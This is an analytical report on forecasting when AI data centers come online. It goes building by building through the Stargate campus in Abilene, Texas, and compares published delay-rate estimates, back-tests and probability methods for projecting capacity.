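SynMax forecasts when construction will end. It treats energization as a separate event and has added thermal drone flights to detect it. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* argues from "common sense and field observation" that the two events fall close together. The gap can be small enough for a forecast of the year, but it was about three months at Fairwater by SynMax's own dates, and it can be far longer at a site waiting for a gas plant.

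A single thermal flight gives only the latest possible start date. The four Meta tents that were giving off heat on August 31, 2026, may have been running for weeks by then. An earlier flight that found them cold would have narrowed the range of possible dates. Thermal cameras are therefore most useful when analysts fly over a site repeatedly, starting before they expect it to open.

Parked cars are weaker evidence. During construction, vehicles, trailers and materials tend to spread across any open ground. As the work ends, paved roads, marked parking spaces and a smaller, steadier number of cars replace them. This shows that the builders are leaving, but the chips may start running before or after that. A nearly empty parking lot could also belong to either an unopened building or one that needs few staff. Epoch AI's comparison at a Texas campus was more informative because it set newer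 buildings beside similar ones already in use.

Company statements are the most direct evidence if they are worded precisely. Some companies report what they have delivered, as Oracle has for Abilene, but a delivered or energized hall may have no chips yet. A statement that a given number of chips is running by a given date, like the one Amazon's cloud chief made about Indiana in October 2025, comes closest to showing that the computing is usable. Even then, a total for a state or company does not show which buildings are open.

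## Forecasting a single campus: Stargate Abilene, building by building

The eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, have much the same design, so the progress of one can help predict when the next will open. Each has 103 MW of IT power and holds about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI keeps a dated log of the site, with the reasoning for each opening date.

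In March 2025, the builder, Crusoe (2025), expected to energize the first two buildings by the end of June and to complete the other six in mid-2026. In a September fact sheet, the chip owner, Oracle (2025), gave mid-2026 as the date for the seven buildings that were not yet running. The table compares these and later projections with the dates now in Epoch AI's log.

| Building | Evidence from outside | Projected date | Date in the log | Status of that date |
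|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chillers in place, June 2025; looked finished, September 26 | First half of 2025 (Crusoe, energized) | September 26, 2025 | Oracle confirmed it was running; full operation is inferred |
| 2 | Unfinished, September 26, 2025; looked finished, January 15, 2026 | First half of 2025 (Crusoe, energized) | December 24, 2025 | Inferred from a state filing |
| 3 | All power and cooling equipment in place, January 15, 2026 | March 2026 (permit); April 1 (Epoch AI) | May 23, 2026 | Inferred |
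| 4 | 80% of chillers in place, January 15, 2026; looked finished, March 24 | March 2026 (permit); April 1 (Epoch AI) | May 23, 2026 | Inferred, probably too early |
| 5 | Light construction, March 24, 2026 | Mid-2026 (Crusoe, complete) | September 10, 2026 | Oracle confirmed delivery by this date |
| 6 | No chillers, March 24, 2026 | Mid-2026 (Crusoe, complete) | September 10, 2026 | Oracle confirmed delivery by this date |
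| 7 and 8 | Roofed, with fit-out continuing, July 28, 2026 | Mid-2026 (Crusoe, complete); July, then November (Epoch AI) | November 1, 2026 | Estimate only |

### The first two buildings

Crews began clearing land for Buildings 1 and 2 around May 31, 2024. By June 28, 2025, Building 1 had its chillers and Oracle had begun delivering racks, but interior work was not due to finish until September. An image from September 26 showed a finished building with cars parked neatly beside it.

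Four days later, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase of the campus, which consisted of two buildings, was "up and running". Cleanview and McNevin, in *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, count both buildings as operational from September. Epoch AI counted only the first, because trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Oracle's fact sheet, dated a week before the announcement, supports Epoch AI's count, since it describes one building as running.

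For Building 2, Epoch AI used the completion date in a TDLR filing for four data halls and an office, which was December 24, 2025. It then checked that date against images, in which the building was unfinished on September 26 and looked as complete as Building 1 by January 15. Because those images are 111 days apart, they are as consistent with completion in early November as on December 24.

Epoch AI added no time to this filed date, although it adds six months to the TDLR dates at Shackelford County. The Abilene filing covered the interior of the data halls, so the difference is reasonable if the Shackelford filings cover only the buildings themselves. A forecaster needs to check which work a filing covers before deciding how much time to add.

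Building 1's measured construction time also depends on the starting point. It was 16 months from Epoch AI's date for land clearing, about 15 from Crusoe's June 2024 start, 14 from McNevin's July start and 12 from Cleanview's date for the start of vertical construction.

Even after buildings opened, the campus went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to Cleanview, which cites reporting by The Information. The log does not record these outages, and none of its images would have shown them.

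### Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished before they were running

On January 15, 2026, Building 3 had all its power and cooling equipment, though some construction continued. Epoch AI thought it was on track to open in three months. By March 24, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, as did the on-site power plant. The building permits also listed March 2026 as the completion date. Epoch AI projected that both buildings would be operational on April 1.

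Once April 1 passed, Epoch AI's count of running capacity included the projection. On April 17, Epoch AI reported that an estimated four of the eight buildings were operational. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, which is about two buildings at 103 MW each.

Oracle's wording did not strictly rule out a third working building, but the company would very likely have mentioned one, because it was under pressure to show progress at the site. In March it had been disputing reports of trouble there, saying that two buildings were operational and the rest were progressing as planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. Another Tom's Hardware article quotes Oracle's denial that any planned capacity at Abilene was delayed, and notes that shareholders were suing the company over its disclosures about the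 buildout.

The smaller number of cars parked beside Buildings 3 and 4 on March 24 was a sign that the new buildings were not ready, but everything else visible from above suggested that they were. Building 4 had its roof by September 26, so the usual allowance of 150 days after a finished roof would have predicted that it would be ready by February 23, which was even further off.

### The revisions of April 22

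Epoch AI changed its timeline on the day of Oracle's post. Its *Changelog* records that the date for reaching 600 MW moved from April 1 to late May, and the date for Buildings 7 and 8 moved from July to November.

The 600 MW here is total facility power for four buildings, which have 412 MW of IT power. The 618 MW that Oracle reported in September is IT power for six buildings. Comparing the two figures directly would greatly understate the campus's growth over the summer, when it added two buildings.

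The correction halved Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity already running at Abilene, from about 509,000 H100e to 255,000. The original forecast was less than two months early for Building 3, a modest error for a project of this size. But for three weeks the database listed forecast capacity as already running, so anyone using it to add up the world's running capacity would have included two buildings that were not yet in use.

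Epoch AI chose May 23 as the new operating date for Buildings 3 and 4 partly because they already looked complete, so it allowed them one more month after Oracle's post. The date would also give them about the same 16 months from land clearing to operation as Building 1. Both reasons are sensible, but neither is direct evidence that the buildings were running.

### Checking the dates against Oracle's deliveries

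Oracle's later statements provide a check on these dates. On June 10, Oracle said it had delivered 42% of Abilene's total capacity, which is 346 MW of the planned 824 MW, or nearly three and a half buildings. Cleanview listed Buildings 3 and 4 as still offline in June, but Oracle's figure suggests that one was probably complete and the other partly filled.

Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk as saying that Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene between June and August, 1.9 times as many as between March and May. He also said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75% of capacity, by September 10.

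These numbers fit together. The first two buildings hold about 100,000 chips, and all eight would hold about 400,000. Adding the deliveries gives:

100,000 + 131,000 / 1.9 ≈ 169,000 chips by the end of May, or 42% of the total

169,000 + 131,000 = 300,000 chips by the end of August, or 75% of the total

Both results match the percentages that Oracle gave, so the delivered buildings evidently contained chips. Epoch AI assumed that Oracle meant chips that were installed and ready to use, since Oracle owns the chips and does not run the facility. The match supports the assumption that the chips were installed. On whether they were ready to use, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Oracle had cut acceptance times, the period in which a customer checks and takes over new capacity, to 24 hours. Magouyrk also said that OpenAI's GPT-6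 Astra was trained at Abilene, so at least some of the chips were working.

If Oracle filled one building at a time and delivered chips at a steady rate, it finished Building 4 in late June or early July, a month or more after the date in the log. Building 5 would have followed in late July or early August. The log dates Building 5's opening to September 10 only because Oracle held its earnings call that day. Epoch AI's timeline is therefore probably too early for Building 4 and too late for Building 5, although its total was right by September.

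The permits for Buildings 3 and 4 gave March 2026 as the date for completing construction, and both buildings did look complete on March 24. Building 3 then opened between Oracle's post on April 22 and its statement on June 10, and Building 4 probably opened about three months after the filed date. Treating the filed date as an opening date would have made a forecast about one to three months too early. Adding six months, as at Shackelford County, would have given September, which was too late by roughly the same amount or more.

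### Predicting Building 8 from Building 3

Epoch AI estimated when the last buildings would open by comparing them with others of the same design on the same campus. In the image from March 24, 2026, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had on September 26, 2025. Building 3 took about seven more months to open, so Epoch AI estimated that Building 8 would also need about seven months.

In general, suppose the newer building looks on date *s* as the older one looked on date *r*. If the older building opened on date *T*, the estimate for the newer one is

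opening date = *s* + (*T* − *r*).

Any error in *T* shifts the forecast by the same number of days. Epoch AI's seven months assume that Building 3 opened in April, but Epoch AI now logs the opening as May 23. That is 239 days after the September image, and adding 239 days to March 24 gives November 18, not November 1. The table shows how the forecast changes with other opening dates for Building 3.

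| Assumed opening of Building 3 | Days after September 26, 2025 | Implied opening of Building 8 |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 (Epoch AI's original projection) | 187 | September 27, 2026 |
| April 22, 2026 (Oracle reports 200 MW) | 208 | October 18, 2026 |
| May 23, 2026 (current log) | 239 | November 18, 2026 |
| June 10, 2026 (Oracle reports 42% delivered) | 257 | December 6, 2026 |

The first row helps explain the April 22 revision. Even with the old date for Building 3, the comparison would have given a date of late September for Building 8, not July. More than half of the four-month delay therefore seems to have come from reassessing the state of the last buildings, and the rest from learning that Building 3 was late.

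The last three rows suggest a range from mid-October to early December, even if the two buildings matched exactly in the images. They matched only "roughly", and Epoch AI had just a few sharp images of the campus, so the true range is wider. The estimate is also not fully independent, because Epoch AI dated Building 3 partly by assuming it took as long as Building 1, and then dated Building 8 from Building 3.

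### When sister buildings differ

The comparison assumes that the two buildings have the same design, equally large crews, and equally fast deliveries of equipment and chips. It also assumes that whatever delayed the first building will delay the second by as much.

Building 6 had no chillers on March 24, but Oracle had delivered it by September 10, at most 170 days later. Building 4 had a finished roof on September 26, 2025, and took at least another 208 days to open, and more likely about nine months. The two buildings were probably at a similar stage in the images from those dates, so a forecaster who used Building 4's timeline to predict Building 6's opening would have picked a date more than a month too late, and perhaps three months or more.

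One possible reason for the delay is the campus's power supply. The first two buildings could use an existing 200 MW substation, expanded in 2024. The other six needed a new 1 GW substation, which was incomplete in September 2025, nearly finished in January and apparently complete by July. If Buildings 3 and 4 had to wait for it, part of their delay did not apply to later buildings. But nobody has published a reason for the delay, and the winter's equipment problems could just as well have slowed the work.

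Practice may also have helped. Cleanview quotes an OpenAI engineer who described Crusoe's strategy to The Information as "fail and iterate". If Crusoe fixed faults from the first buildings before finishing the later ones, the later ones would open faster, but the buildings would be less alike. A design change can also delay a building, as it did when Core Scientific had to adapt its Denton buildings for newer servers.

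The comparison can also fail because the buildings receive their chips in sequence. If Building 8 really resembled Building 3, which already had some of its chillers by September, then from the outside it was apparently no further behind in March than Building 6. Yet Oracle delivered Building 6 first. Technicians can fill only so many halls at once, so the last building may be ready while they are still working on the others. In that case, its opening date depends more on the rate of chip deliveries than on its own construction.

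The last two buildings need about 100,000 chips. At the summer's pace of 131,000 in 92 days, Oracle would deliver them in about 70 days, finishing around November 19 if it started on September 10. This date is close to the corrected sister-building estimate, but it assumes both buildings were ready for their racks on time.

### The last two buildings

Oracle's own schedule also pointed to late autumn. On its June 10 earnings call, Oracle promised another 35% of Abilene's capacity within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter, according to Moomoo's machine-made transcript, *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Converge Digest's *Oracle's AI Infrastructure Business Drives 93% IaaS Growth* reports the same schedule. Oracle nearly met the first target, reporting 75% on September 10 against an implied 77% by September 8. The rest would be due by the end of November if Oracle meant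 its fiscal quarter, or by early December if it meant another 90 days.

November is therefore a reasonable estimate for Buildings 7 and 8, more likely in the second half of the month. But Oracle gave no date for them on its September call, and neither Oracle nor Crusoe appears to have confirmed since then that they are running. Epoch AI moved them into current capacity in its log on November 1 because the projected date had arrived. The same practice led it to count Buildings 3 and 4 too early in April.

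Oracle has confirmed 618 MW of the 824 MW of IT power that Epoch AI now lists at Abilene. Multiplying the confirmed figure by 1.4 gives 865 MW of total facility power. The campus needs its seventh building to pass a gigawatt, so that milestone and the 2.4 years it supposedly took to reach it from land clearing are still estimates.

Oracle reported its last two sets of results on June 10 and September 10, so the next should come around December 10. If Oracle then reports that all eight buildings have been delivered, forecasters will know that the final two were delivered between the September and December calls, but not whether the November 1 forecast was right.

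## How often projected dates are missed

Abilene's opening dates slipped by weeks or months even though one builder was repeating one design there. One campus can't show how often projects run late, so forecasters need a long list of projects with dates recorded in advance and a later check on which ones opened. ERCOT did this for large electricity users in Texas and, based on the results, moved their projected dates 180 days later. Published estimates of how much will miss its date nationally or worldwide range from about a quarter to a half, but they use different lists of projects and different definitions of "late".

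### What counts as late

The most widely quoted figures come from Sightline Climate. In February 2026 its database held 777 data centers worldwide, each larger than 50 MW and announced since 2024. Sightline analyst Wang (2026), in *Data center outlook*, counted at least 16 GW due in 2026 across roughly 140 of them. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. Wang thought 30 to 50% of the 16 GW was unlikely to open in 2026.

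Part of the reason was the record for 2025, when 110 projects were due. Wang's summary and a March press release from Sightline Climate (2026) both say that 26% of expected *capacity* slipped. But Sightline's report, as quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026), says that 26% of the *projects* were late, or about 29 of the 110. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) also gives a share of projects. The two shares would match only if the late projects were, on average, the same size as the rest.

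Another 10% of the projects quietly changed their dates. If a developer moves an opening from October to the following March and then meets the new date, the project is on time by the latest schedule even though it opened five months later than first planned. Counting these projects as late would raise the 2025 rate to 36%, if both percentages are shares of projects.

*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline counts a project due in 2026 as late if it slips into 2027 or later. The rule therefore excludes a ten-month slip from February to December but includes a one-month slip from December to January. It also groups delayed projects with dead ones. Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a development is dead, although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations at the time.

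Sightline predicts that 30 to 50% of the 16 GW will be late, but its own construction count implies 69%. It counted 5 GW under construction in February, and at its typical build times of 12 to 18 months, the other 11 GW should not open until 2027. For only 30 to 50% to slip, between 3 and 6 GW with no visible construction in February would have to open by December. Axios reported that Sightline thought this possible only with dramatic acceleration. A simpler explanation is that more than 5 GW was already under construction.

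In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) reported findings from Currence, formerly Sightline. It appeared to be an update but had no new figures that would help settle this. The article gives the same 777 projects, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction as in February, though five months of building must have changed the last figure. The company's founders, Zou and Taylor, announced the new name in a June letter, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*, where they also wrote that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. That claim concerns cancellations over many years, so it neither confirms nor updates the forecast for 2026.

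SynMax uses a different threshold, a delay of more than three months. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported SynMax data suggesting that about 40% of US data center projects due that year would probably be that late. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) summarizes the findings. SynMax compared satellite images with company statements, permits and interviews. At OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, crews had cleared six building plots by early April but were building on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. It also saw only one building under construction at OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus in Milam County, Texas.

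OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the developer of the Milam County site, all said their projects were on schedule, but none published the schedule they were referring to. Tom's Hardware treats the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for all of Shackelford, but Vantage had promised only the first building by then. The disagreement is therefore about whether that building would be ready in late 2026 or in 2027.

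Investment banks make similar estimates. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will come online on time. The table compares these estimates.

| Estimate | Published | Sample | What counts as late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, for 2025 | February 2026 | 110 projects worldwide | Not open by the end of 2025 | 26%, plus 10% re-dated |
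| Sightline, for 2026 | February 2026 | About 140 projects worldwide, 16 GW | Not open until 2027 or later | 30 to 50% (forecast) |
| SynMax, for 2026 | April 2026 | US projects due in 2026 | More than three months after the projected date | About 40% (forecast) |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | Capacity due in the next one to two years | Not on time, including cancellations | 40 to 50% (forecast) |

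Only the 2025 figure describes something that had already happened. The other three are predictions, and nobody can check the two for 2026 until that year is over.

### Which projects belong on the list

On April 1, 2026, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about the shortage of electrical equipment. The article put US capacity due in 2026 at about 12 GW, with 5 GW under construction. Within days, other outlets reported that half of the country's planned data centers had been delayed or canceled, presenting a forecast about 2026 openings as a fact about all planned data centers.

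In SemiAnalysis's June 18 reply, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that Sightline's list leans toward large, publicly announced projects from inexperienced developers, the kind most likely to slip. They said the two big technology companies building the most had more than 5 GW under construction between them in the United States, not counting projects by outside developers. Most of the capacity that Sightline expected to be late had not reached construction, and SemiAnalysis had never scheduled it for 2026. Its model puts such projects in 2028 or later.

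Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open in 2026, but satellite images showed no work on the ground and the company's website offered little besides a contact button. Some public trackers list all 1.2 GW of Cloudburst's Texas campus as due in 2026, although the company had promised only 50 MW by then. These trackers will later report 1.2 GW as late when at most 50 MW is.

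SemiAnalysis also gave little weight to local bans. By April at least 12 states had bills to pause data center construction, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted pauses, but SemiAnalysis tracked no projects past the early stages in those places. Maine came closest to a statewide ban, which its governor vetoed, but less than 5 MW was planned there. Opposition has grown, though. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, delayed or canceled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It doesn't say how many of the 75 had a tenant, equipment or an opening date in the next year or two, so its count can't be used to calculate a rate of missed dates.

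Besides unrealistic announcements, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe serious projects that run late. Some are advanced but have overly optimistic schedules, such as those of Nebius and Core Scientific. Others are well funded but held up by permits or opposition, such as Project Jupiter. But they said these projects had little effect on total capacity. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had revised its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centers that the big technology companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent from developers.

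Other evidence supports the complaint about Sightline's list. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2025. SynMax's study of build times implies that the United States alone added about 11 GW that year, since it gives 9 GW as 82% of the US total. The firms may measure capacity differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 5 GW. Sightline leaves out smaller data centers and any announced before 2024. The 2024 cutoff also skews the list toward projects with hurried schedules, because any that were due in 2025 had less than two years between announcement and planned opening. The large campuses in the earlier table took a median of about two years, even counting only from land clearing.

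Established developers also miss dates. Wang told Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer companies, which agrees with SemiAnalysis. But Wang's clearest example was QTS, the developer that built Microsoft's campus near Atlanta. QTS, which publishes the status of its projects, had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026 despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

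SemiAnalysis's small revisions are also weaker evidence than they look, because they show only that the forecast was stable, and a stable forecast can be wrong. The revisions are net figures, so a 300 MW delay at one site and a 300 MW addition at another would cancel out. Knuhtsen and colleagues also count as a success their prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. In June the prediction matched the company's own guidance, but the date was still six months away.

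Sightline and SemiAnalysis can both be right about delays. Suppose that of the 12 GW due in the United States in 2026, the 5 GW under construction opens on time and the other 7 GW doesn't. Sightline would correctly report that 58% was late, while SemiAnalysis would see no delay because it never expected the 7 GW that year. Their estimates of how much will open still conflict. If 30 to 50% of the 12 GW slipped, 6 to 8.4 GW would open, while SemiAnalysis was forecasting 21 GW, according to SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16*.

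SynMax's own forecast lies between the two, 24 to 33% below SemiAnalysis's but roughly twice what Sightline's figures imply. SynMax reasons that about 2 GW of the 21 GW had not cleared land by the summer, and that several more gigawatts would have to finish earlier than its median dates. It had tracked just under 35 GW of projects that cleared land since April 2025, and believes these include nearly everything opening from 2025 through 2027.

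SynMax concludes that projects already under construction are on schedule and that the delays come before land clearing, but its numbers don't quite support this. Projects without cleared land account for only 2 GW of a gap of 5 to 7 GW, so most of the gap must come from projects that had started but whose public dates were too early. Shackelford and Milam County, its examples in April, were also under construction. SynMax probably means that these projects are on the schedule it projected, not the public one.

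SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) counts a project as delayed if construction is behind the date in a company's guidance to investors or the date listed by IIR Energy, a data vendor and SynMax partner. By that measure, several projects due in the following few quarters were ahead of schedule in June 2026. SynMax was more worried about late 2027, to which developers had deferred about 4.5 GW. Half of the projects originally promised for the fourth quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024. Many of those promised for the fourth quarter of 2027 had not cleared land by June 2026, with about the same time left.

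A later post, SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is*, still puts 2026 below 21 GW but gives another reason, a shortage of advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory into one AI chip. That shortage would leave finished buildings without chips, whereas the earlier post was about buildings that would not be finished. The two forecasts may therefore be about different events, and counting completed buildings at the end of the year would test only the earlier one.

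### A list of 168 projects, checked ten months later

SynMax has also published the best available check on a list of projected dates. On September 8, 2025, IIR Energy's list included 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, due online by June 30, 2026. SynMax found that only half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, came online on time, even though every project was due within ten months.

Yet about 10 GW came online in all, because another 5.3 GW came from projects that IIR added to its database after September. (The two parts add up to 10.8 GW, so SynMax seems to have rounded its total down.) Few large data centers go from bare ground to operation in under ten months, so most of these additions were probably under construction in September but missing from the list. A forecast of total new capacity based on the list would have been only 2 to 10% too high, because the missing projects nearly made up for the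 late ones, but forecasts of when individual data centers would open would have been much less accurate.

That result fits the small revisions in SemiAnalysis's total. It also means that a forecaster who applied a 50% delay rate to such a list would badly underestimate new capacity unless they also allowed for projects missing from it. The section "Forecasting total capacity across many sites" covers how modelers do this.

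SynMax was mainly testing its own forecasts. It estimates an earliest, a median and a latest completion date for each project, using the construction visible in satellite images and the time past projects took. In the back-check, it compared the date on IIR's list with its own earliest and median dates, and treated an earlier IIR date as a warning that the project would be late. A "success" is a warning that proved correct, so a 99% success rate means that 99% of the capacity in that group missed its listed date.

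| IIR's listed date | Projects | Capacity | Projects that missed the date | Share of capacity that missed it | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest date | 12 | 2.2 GW | 11 (92%) | 99% | 282 days |
| Between the earliest and median dates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 31 (79%) | 79% | 106 days |
| Before the median date | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66 (66%) | 69% | 192 days |

The strongest result is that only one of the 12 projects with listed dates SynMax thought physically impossible, a 30 MW facility, opened on time. Anyone with a free satellite image can apply the same reasoning. In September 2025, SynMax found no land clearing at the site of a 50 MW data center in Warrenton, Virginia, due on June 30, 2026, and gave it practically no chance of opening by July.

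The bottom group is harder to interpret. It should contain everything in the two groups above, since any date before SynMax's earliest date is also before its median. But those two groups add up to 51 projects and 5.5 GW, while the bottom group has 100 projects and 7.5 GW. SynMax doesn't explain the other 49 projects. All three headings in its table include "within 90 days", which may refer to a filter that left some projects out of the narrower groups.

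SynMax describes the bottom group as a coin-flip, with accuracy near 50%, "exactly as probability theory predicts". The table gives 66% of projects and 69% of capacity, and probability theory doesn't predict 50% for this group. A project has an even chance of finishing after its median date, so its chance of missing IIR's date is higher if that date is well before the median. A group made up entirely of such projects should miss more than half the time. The right test of the median is whether about half of the 168 projects finished before their own median dates. SynMax has not published that count.

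Half of the listed capacity was late, so a forecaster who predicted that every project would be late would have been right for 50% of it without looking at any images. Compared with that baseline, 69% is a modest improvement and 99% is a large one.

The back-check supports SynMax's method more strongly than the advertised rates suggest. Of the 11 GW on the list, 5.5 GW was late, and 5.2 GW of that was in the bottom group. Of the 3.5 GW whose listed dates fell after SynMax's median, then, only about 0.3 GW, or 9%, was late. Because the published figures are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about a fifth, still far below the bottom group's 69%. The images evidently helped SynMax judge which listed dates were believable.

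SynMax sells these forecasts and chose which list to test, and outsiders can't see the 168 projects. The actual start dates came from vendors, which usually report only the quarter, so some projects may be in the wrong column because their dates are off by a few weeks. SynMax also doesn't say how it measured the average shift for projects that had still not opened. The 192-day figure for the bottom group is close to ERCOT's 180-day correction, but it covers only projects that SynMax had already identified as likely to be late.

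### Five campuses that were due to reach a gigawatt

Epoch AI's forecasts are easier to check because it publishes them site by site. On November 4, 2025, it named five campuses likely to reach 1 GW of total facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. The table compares those months with the latest site logs, converting IT power to facility power with Epoch AI's usual multipliers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* applies a multiplier of 1.2 to "hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon". It is unclear whether Microsoft and Meta qualify, so the table shows the results for their campuses both ways.

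| Campus | 1 GW forecast in November 2025 | 1 GW on latest estimates | Facility power at that point | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | 910 MW × 1.2 = 1.09 GW | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | By June 15, 2026 | 946 MW × 1.4 = 1.32 GW | Up to 4 months late |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, "borderline" | Not expected | 636 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 = 0.76 to 0.89 GW when complete | Capacity revised down; last buildings about 3 months late |
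| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | January to July 2027 | 740 MW × 1.4, or 868 MW × 1.2 = 1.04 GW | 8 to 14 months late |
| Abilene (Oracle and OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 1, 2026 (unconfirmed) | 824 MW × 1.4 = 1.15 GW | 4 months late |

None of the five was early. The forecasts for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were made only two or three months ahead and still missed by about that much. Colossus 2 may have been slightly less late than the table shows, because Epoch AI logged 490 MW of IT power on April 6 and 946 MW on June 15, and the site could have passed a gigawatt of facility power at any time between those dates.

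The Fayetteville projection missed on size as well as time, so recording the campus simply as "late" would mix two kinds of error. Epoch AI dates the last two of its four buildings to June 14, about three months after the campus was supposed to reach 1 GW. It now treats 636 MW of IT power as the full size, so waiting longer won't bring those four buildings to 1 GW. Microsoft may not have changed anything, because Epoch AI had called the site borderline from the start, and 1 GW of facility power is still within the usual error of its estimates. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

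Prometheus has the longest delay, mostly because of power. Besides the northern tents already waiting for gas plants, Epoch AI lists a third group of six tents that depends on a plant scheduled for the third quarter of 2028.

The failure rate for these five forecasts depends on the definition of "late". All five campuses (100%) missed the forecast month. Four (80%) missed it by more than three months, the threshold SynMax used in April, if Fayetteville counts as a miss. Under Sightline's calendar-year rule, only Prometheus and Fayetteville (40%) missed, assuming that Epoch AI is right about Abilene.

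The error in the combined capacity was much smaller. If every forecast had been right, the five campuses would have had a combined facility power of at least 5 GW by the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's current logs, they had 4.2 to 4.4 GW on that date, or 12 to 16% less. Colossus 2 had well over 1 GW by then, which made up for part of the shortfall at Abilene and Prometheus.

These five are not a random sample. Epoch AI named them because it expected them to pass a gigawatt soon, so sites with overly optimistic forecasts were more likely to make the list than sites with overly cautious ones. They also belong to some of the richest companies in the industry, which should make their schedules more reliable than those of the developers SemiAnalysis complains about.

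A second set of projections for the same campuses, in H100-equivalents (H100e), comes from a later Epoch AI chart with observations up to May 28, 2026. The chart projected that New Carlisle would reach about 820,000 H100e on June 21, but Epoch AI now dates that step to October 19, four months later. Prometheus was projected to reach about a million in October 2026, but the current log doesn't show that level until July 2027. Colossus 2 reached 1.1 million about two weeks earlier than projected. Epoch AI's log still lists the projected dates for Fayetteville and Abilene as their opening dates, but no company statement or image from that time confirms either one, so the unchanged dates don't prove that the projections were right.

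The chart also shows why forecasters need to save old versions of the data. It lists Prometheus as the largest AI data center in the world on May 28, with an "observed" 760,000 H100e. The current log gives about 419,000 for the same day, because Epoch AI later decided that the tents had not been running. Someone who checked the forecasts in June would have found that Prometheus was growing quickly, but the same check today would show that it had added nothing since January.

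The same correction may be needed again. The newest version of Epoch AI's database page lists Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power, up from the 471 MW that its analysts supported with infrared video in August. The site log had projected 676 MW for November 30, when the first two gas plants were both supposed to be fully running. The last drone images the log mentions, from September 8, show the northern plant's turbines installed but not yet operating.

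## Forecasting total capacity across many sites

IIR's list was wrong about half of its capacity but came within 10% of the total, because projects missing from the list made up for the late ones. Forecasters can't rely on such errors canceling out. A sounder method is to multiply each site's capacity by its probability of opening by a certain date, then add up the results. The probability depends on the last milestone the site has passed and how long earlier sites took to open after reaching it.

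### From a milestone to a probability

Suppose a site passed a milestone, such as land clearing, *s* months ago and still isn't online. The chance that it will be online by month *t*, counting from the same milestone, is

P(online by *t* | not online by *s*) = [F(*t*) − F(*s*)] / [1 − F(*s*)].

The vertical bar means "given that". F(*t*) is the share of past sites that came online within *t* months of the milestone, and F(*s*) is the share that did so within *s* months. The top of the fraction is the share that came online between months *s* and *t*, and the bottom is the share that took longer than *s* months. The formula excludes past sites that came online within *s* months because the new site has already taken longer than they did.

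The eight campuses in the earlier table of build times took 8, 16, 16, 21, 27, 30, 33 and 42 months from land clearing to first operation. Suppose crews began clearing a new site 18 months ago, and a forecaster wants the chance that it will open within the next 12 months. Then *s* is 18 and *t* is 30. Three of the eight campuses opened within 18 months, so F(18) = 0.375, and six opened within 30 months, so F(30) = 0.75:

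(0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.60, or 60%.

Counting also gives 60%, since five campuses took longer than 18 months and three of those five had opened by month 30. On the day clearing began, the chance of opening within 12 months would have been one in eight. Eight campuses are too few for a serious forecast, and leaving out Ridgeland, which took 27 months, would lower the 60% to 50%.

A long wait does not always mean that the opening is near. Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, describe a forecast that the consulting firm DNV made with ERCOT, using load records from 54 Texas data centers and crypto mines. At the 28 cloud data centers, the median time from first drawing power to starting computing work was 88 days, but a quarter took longer than 446 days. A newly connected site therefore had an even chance of starting within 88 days. For a site still waiting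 on day 88, the chance of starting by day 446 was

(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

A site that still had not started computing after 88 days had an even chance of waiting almost another year, because the quicker sites had already started. The start dates are rough because they are judgments based on each site's load curve. Only six of the 54 sites were AI data centers, and at least half of those started immediately.

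### The chance that a site is never finished

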